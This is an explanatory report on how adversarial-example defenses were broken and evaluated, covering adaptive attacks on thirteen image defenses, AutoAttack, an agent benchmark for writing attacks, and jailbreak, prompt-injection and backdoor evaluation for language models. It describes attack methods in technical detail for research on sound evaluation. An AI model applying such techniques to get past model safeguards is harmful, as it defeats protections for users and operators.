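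The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the defenders had tried, and needed no new techniques. The Fourier defense compresses each image and restores an approximate version before classifying it. The defenders had built adversarial examples for the classifier alone and shown that compression made them harmless. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in their attack, which was easy because every operation in it had a usable gradient. Their attack then needed to change only about as many pixels as an attack on an undefended model. The original robustness claim was also implausible, since changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently.

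Other evaluations failed because the attacker's loss did not track success. "The Odds are Odd" assumes that random noise disturbs adversarial examples more than genuine images. For an input x with predicted label y, it computes a score for every other label i:

$$\text{score}_i = s_1 + s_2, \qquad s_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,[m_i(x+\delta)], \qquad s_2 = -m_i(x)$$

Here mᵢ is the logit for label i minus the logit for y, and δ is random noise. The term s₁ is large if noise often makes the model switch to label i, and s₂ is large if the model is very confident in y. The defense rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold for any i.

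PGD keeps raising the model's confidence in a wrong label, so s₂ becomes abnormally large and reveals the attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, which leaves the image so close to the boundary between two labels that noise easily moves it back across. This makes s₁ large. Running either attack for longer does not help, because neither is designed to find an image that the detector would accept.

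Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a genuine image of another class, x_t, and altered x into an image x′ with nearly the same logits z, by minimizing

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2.$$

The smaller this loss, the more x′ looks like a genuine image of the other class to both the classifier and the detector. The attack always fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 17% of the adversarial images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging the attack's loss over the noise reduced detection to zero. The defenders had also averaged over the noise, but they used PGD's usual loss, and most of their attacks had failed.

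### k-Winners-Take-All

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019), Xiao and colleagues masked gradients on purpose. They proposed a function that "purposely invalidates" the gradient at many points. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

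In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, a layer with 1,000 outputs would keep 100. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the network's predictions jump. Between jumps the loss is roughly flat, so the gradient describes only the current flat region and doesn't show how the loss changes beyond it.

Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy for a network with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then smoothed out the jumps by estimating the average slope of the loss around each image from 20,000 random perturbations. An attack that followed these estimates for 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. Adversarial training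 would have worked better without the new function, probably because the attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

Xiao and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2019, three months after the guidelines appeared, but its evaluation had skipped several of the checks:

- **Gradient-free attacks.** They used only transfer attacks, built on a separately trained copy of the network. The checklist asks for at least one gradient-free attack and one that uses only the final label.
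- **Accuracy against budget.** They did not plot this curve, which might have exposed the masking.
- **Convergence.** Their attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.
- **Attacks suited to the threat model.** Two of their attacks minimize ℓ2 distance, although the budget was an ℓ∞ one. Accuracy under these should have been much higher than under proper ℓ∞ attacks, but was often within a few percentage points. This suggests that the ℓ∞ attacks were weak.

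Xiao and colleagues argued that a transfer attack from an independently trained copy was "the strongest black-box attack." According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Black-box attacks are also sometimes stronger than gradient-based ones. If a defender rounds a network's logits very finely, the gradient becomes zero or undefined, but an attacker can still compare the outputs for two slightly different images to find which way to change the image.

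### Warning signs in published results

Some of the thirteen papers contained evidence against their own claims. Li and colleagues (2019) had proposed a generative classifier, which measures how well each label would explain the image. For each label, one network produces random internal descriptions of the image, and two others reconstruct the image and the label from them. The classifier combines four of the resulting scores, and a detector rejects inputs with unusual results.

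Their own attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero even with a budget of 0.5 on MNIST, a sign that the attacks had failed. The paper passed review even though Athalye and colleagues had already listed this as a sign of masked gradients in 2018.

Tramèr and colleagues found another problem when they tried random noise, a test that the guidelines place in the lowest tier. A few thousand tries per image reduced MNIST accuracy below 50%, mainly because the classifier's own randomness made it mislabel even unaltered images 5–10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabeled it.

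To build a more reliable attack, the team compared the four scores and found that only one, the error in reconstructing the label, differed much between labels. Running PGD on that score alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the classifier works from features that another network extracts. Changing an image so that its features matched those of a genuine image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

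Verma and Swami (2019), who proposed the defense with error-correcting codes, misread the same kind of warning. They trained a set of networks on different yes-or-no tasks and chose the label whose code best matched the answers. Accuracy was still nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5, but they cited its decline as "crucial evidence" that the defense did not rely on gradient masking. But the defense applied several functions in a row that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these functions and changing the loss reduced accuracy below 20%. Targeting each wrong label in turn, with five random starts, reduced it below 5%.

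### Why such papers pass review

Carlini blamed the failures partly on the difficulty of evaluating defenses. Researchers trained in machine learning are not used to thinking like attackers, and checking someone else's evaluation is even harder. Qualified reviewers are also scarce. He estimated that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 defense papers, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who could not spot a weak evaluation.

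Incentives make this worse. Conferences rarely publish negative results, so a researcher who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it. Carlini argued that good attacks take time, and that authors have little reason to spend it when nobody requires them to. He did not accuse anyone of deliberately weakening an evaluation.

He was most concerned that reviewers accepted papers promising high accuracy under every threat model and rejected sound ones with narrower aims. This is an experienced researcher's impression, and he named no rejected papers. The thirteen defenses fit it only loosely, since each paper claimed robustness to limited changes under particular distances. The cases of Li and colleagues and of Verma and Swami are better evidence for his point about reviewers, because their papers contained the warning signs.

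Carlini also wrote that the defenses had failed in basically the same way as those of 2018 and offered no deep new lesson. That is true of k-Winners-Take-All, but less so of "The Odds are Odd." In their joint study, Carlini, Tramèr, Brendel and Madry called loss functions that do not track an attack's success a "deeper issue" than loss functions that are hard to optimize.

Security reviewers have made similar mistakes since. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reported that a leading security conference had accepted a defense with mathematically impossible results. He reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of the evaluation code.

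### What the reviewers said about the study

NeurIPS accepted the study of thirteen defenses in 2020, though its reviewers had reservations. According to NeurIPS's review page for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the reviewer who cited the guidelines objected that earlier papers had already broken many defenses and given advice on testing them, and that the new attacks relied on known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues agreed that the techniques were known. They argued that if known techniques were enough to break every defense, the defenders' problem was how they used them, and a worked account of each attack could help. After reading their reply, the reviewer wrote that it had answered the concerns about earlier work.

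Two reviewers complained that most of the useful detail was in the supplement. One suggested covering fewer defenses in more depth, but conceded that there was a case for presenting every result. Another noted that most of the thirteen defenses did not rely on adversarial training. The study therefore provides little evidence against the Madry lab's own defense. Defenses that combined adversarial training with a new idea were often less robust than adversarial training alone.

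A reviewer with a security background praised the study for exposing weak evaluations but wanted a more precise threat model for each defense, including whether the attacker could see the training data, the gradients, the scores or only the labels. The study did specify white-box attackers, who know the architecture and weights and can therefore compute gradients, scores and labels. It mainly left open whether they could see the training data. After the authors replied, the reviewer was still not satisfied and wrote that "simply saying white box attack is not sufficient."

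## 2020 to 2026: automated attacks, AI attackers and language models

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers also questioned a central claim of Tramèr and colleagues' study of thirteen defenses, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". The reviewers pointed to AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen had released in March 2020. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run on a classifier without choosing any settings. If it worked on every defense, experts would not need to design a new attack for each one.

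### AutoAttack

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein praised the 2019 guidelines but reported that even researchers who tried to follow them could end up with a poor evaluation. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without being retuned for each defense.

PGD's step size is often set badly. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving it, the attack resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

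The usual loss, cross-entropy, causes a different problem because it depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct. The classifier then assigns that class a probability of about 88%, and the gradient is usable. If the defender multiplies every logit by 100, the classifier still picks the same label for every image, but the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to zero. PGD can no longer make progress, although the model is no more robust than before. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

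$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, the maximum is over the other labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. The loss becomes positive once the classifier predicts a wrong label.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of these losses and adds two attacks of other kinds, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the predicted label. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. AutoAttack counts the model as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, which is the image-by-image calculation the guidelines recommend.

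Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. On the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken the defenders 180 restarts of PGD. The Madry lab's CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Many of the worst overestimates therefore came from mistakes that a program can avoid. Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not present it as the ultimate attack.

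### Where a fixed set of attacks falls short

Tramèr and colleagues replied to the reviewers that these results supported their position. Against k-Winners-Take-All, the defense that masks gradients on purpose, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.5%, while their adaptive attack reduced it to almost zero. Their attacks had also done better than AutoAttack on at least three other defenses.

AutoAttack also expects an ordinary classifier. Five of the thirteen defenses try to detect adversarial examples, and the hard part of attacking them is finding a loss that accounts for the detector. Researchers also can't apply AutoAttack directly to a speech-to-text model, or to the Fourier defense, which limits how many pixels an attacker may change. Most of the models that Croce and Hein tested used adversarial training, which changes how a network learns but still produces an ordinary network, so an attacker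 usually has nothing special to adapt to.

Tramèr and colleagues also described how to build a useless defense that AutoAttack cannot break. A defender takes a model on which FAB and Square Attack already fail, then adds a rounding step that removes the gradients Auto-PGD needs. An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it.

The reviewer who had asked for automated strategies wrote afterwards that the comparison was much clearer. Another had asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed an adaptive attack, and the authors gave examples but no total. The results for k-Winners-Take-All partly support both sides. AutoAttack cut the defense's reported accuracy by more than 30 points, which was enough to refute the original claim, but still made a nearly worthless defense look somewhat robust.

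### A leaderboard with entry rules

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for a public leaderboard, which held more than 120 evaluations by 2021. To keep the test reliable, they excluded classifiers that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimization problem for each input, because no standard attack works well on all of these. They acknowledged that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but preferred that to listing defenses with badly inflated scores.

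The leaderboard's maintainers invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks even on the models they had accepted, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model. They tried a simple adaptive attack themselves on k-Winners-Take-All. Square Attack had beaten AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks on this model by more than ten points, which the guidelines list as a sign of gradient masking. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

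Because of this case, Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack display a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. This automates one of the 2019 sanity checks, but someone still has to respond with a better attack.

Later work automated the choice of attacks as well. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents AutoAE, a program that builds combinations of the attacks in AutoAttack. AutoAE doesn't help when attacking a defense requires a new kind of loss.

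### Testing the attack

The test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which 11 of 13 published evaluations failed, deals with a narrower problem: whether an attack is strong enough for the defense in question. For each image, the researchers plant adversarial examples in a copy of the defended network and see whether the attack finds them:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, most of them well inside the perturbation budget and at least one exactly at its edge.
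2. Run the copies through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. If it separates them perfectly, every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget. Otherwise, skip the image.
4. Run the defender's attack on the altered network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If these succeed nearly as often, the result says little for the attack.

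The team required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defense succeeded on 4%, which led the team to a bug in the evaluation code that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly and reduced the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

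Detectors need a second, reversed test, in which the attack must find a planted example that the detector rejects. Otherwise an attack that ignores the detector might pass by luck. Yang and colleagues had evaluated their own detector with an attack that ignored it, and that attack failed both tests. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reduced the defense's robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

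The test wrongly passed two of the thirteen original evaluations. In one, the researchers had set the attack to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The altered network makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test could not expose this flaw. In the other, random changes found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy. Four later attacks that had broken the defenses they targeted failed the test, including parts of AutoAttack in two cases. These attacks were strong enough to refute the defenders' claims, though stronger ones may exist.

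The test still needs an expert to set its difficulty and adapt it to unusual designs, and this may be impossible for some classifiers. But it makes unsound evaluations easier to criticize. Previously, a critic usually had to break a defense to show that its evaluation was unsound. Zimmermann and colleagues compared their test to finding a faulty line in a proof, which discredits the proof without showing that the theorem is false.

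### AI agents as attackers

An AI agent can read a defense's code and write an attack to suit it, which a fixed set of attacks cannot do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents did this on 75 implementations of image defenses. The researchers narrowed 612,495 research papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defenses and had public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defenses to make them easy to analyze.

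An agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return altered versions within the budget. Carlini and colleagues preferred to report each defense's remaining accuracy, but for a single score they counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. A perfect score may be out of reach, because even AutoAttack left the Madry lab's CIFAR-10 network with slightly more than half of its accuracy on unaltered images, which would not count as a break.

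General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses, so the team built a special agent that worked in four steps. It first had to get the model running in a standard form that took an image and returned class probabilities. It then had to make the model differentiable so that it could compute gradients, attack it with FGSM, and finally attack it with PGD. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each language model got through at each step in the team's March 2025 results.

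| Step | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM works | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD works | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the highest number of real defenses, 11 of 51, and 13 of the 24 tidied ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the tidied defenses but only about 6 of the real ones (a figure caption in the paper gives 9). A test on tidied code alone would have ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher, although it did worse on real research code.

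In half of its 40 failures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never began an attack because it could not get the defended model into the standard form. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. These are software problems, and coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026.

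Agents also failed at tasks that called for more expertise. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could run PGD but never found the right way to repair the gradients. Giving agents a published attack on the same defense did not help much. Still, the attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had spent two months on thirteen defenses. Defenders could therefore afford to try an agent even if it often failed.

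### Language models

All of these methods rely on a clear definition of success. An image attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the change is within budget, which a computer can check. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argued that attacks on language models lack such a definition. They first posted the paper in 2025 and published it at ICML in 2026 as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

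Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Nobody has a formal definition of harmful content, and there is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Such limits make sense for images because replacing a cat with a dog ought to change the label. But a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so researchers let attackers write anything. Some also let them retrain the model. Yet simply asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence may produce harmful text without revealing a real weakness.

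Attacks on language models are also harder to search for. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly in the direction of a gradient, as they can with a pixel. Automated attacks often search for inputs that make the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that", which is only a rough proxy for a harmful answer. Rando and colleagues wrote that human attackers still found worse failures than automated methods did. If so, a defender cannot rely on an automated suite like AutoAttack to test a language model.

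Results are also hard to measure. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defense whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through harmful answers that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so researchers must measure usefulness too. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make a result impossible to reproduce.

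The difficulty varies between attacks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. If the aim is to make the model send an email, anyone can check whether it did, but the range of possible attacks is enormous.

Rando and colleagues considered the reply that the field is finally studying real security problems instead of toy ones. They accepted that showing a serious vulnerability can be valuable even without precise definitions. But for scientific progress they recommended narrower problems with formal rules, like the ℓp budgets used for images. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" gives a similar defense of those budgets.

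Their argument is stronger for measuring robustness than for refuting claims about it. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks had defeated all twelve language-model defenses they re-tested. A critic can disprove a defender's claim with enough clear successes, but the defender has to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of.

### A stricter standard for defenses

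Some researchers think this difference in the burden of proof has become unfair. Zhang (2026) argued in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential". In Zhang's view, attackers need only break one version of one model, in conditions that suit them, while defenders have to show that their method works across many models and datasets and against attacks adapted to it, without making the system much slower or less accurate.

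Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Eleven of the surveys cited more attacks than defenses. But the totals depend heavily on which topics the surveys covered. One on black-box attacks cited 172 attack papers and five defense papers, while one on provable robustness cited 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Defenses also outnumbered attacks among the cited papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, where many of the broken image defenses appeared. Even a clear excess of attack papers would not show that reviewers judge defenses more harshly.

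*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* had defended the strict standard by calling robustness a "negative goal", a claim that no attack will work. Attackers and defenders have different burdens of proof because they make different claims. Defenders can limit what they must prove by stating a precise threat model. Someone who claims 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes up to a certain size does not have to show that the method works on other datasets or against larger changes, and the guidelines hold attackers to the same limits.

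Reviewers have often failed to enforce the strict standard. They accepted all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, as well as the evaluations that failed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. Research on backdoors provides similar evidence. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a pattern in an image. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defenses from leading conferences. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). Abad and colleagues claim in their introduction that defenders "almost never" run such tests, which their own count contradicts. But they also note that considering an adaptive attacker does not by itself show that a defense works, so 58% probably overstates how many received a serious test.

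Zhang's point about the effort required is stronger. A defender has to do the work of searching thoroughly for attacks and, as Carlini had observed, gains little by finding one. Tests that take less work to run would help more than a lower standard, which would let more useless defenses through. AutoAttack already provides such a test for ordinary image classifiers.

Zhang's complaint about favorable conditions also has merit. For instance, some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the model trains on one example at a time, which is unusual in practice. The 2019 rules for attackers cover attempts to break a particular defense, so they do not require researchers who attack an undefended system to choose realistic conditions.
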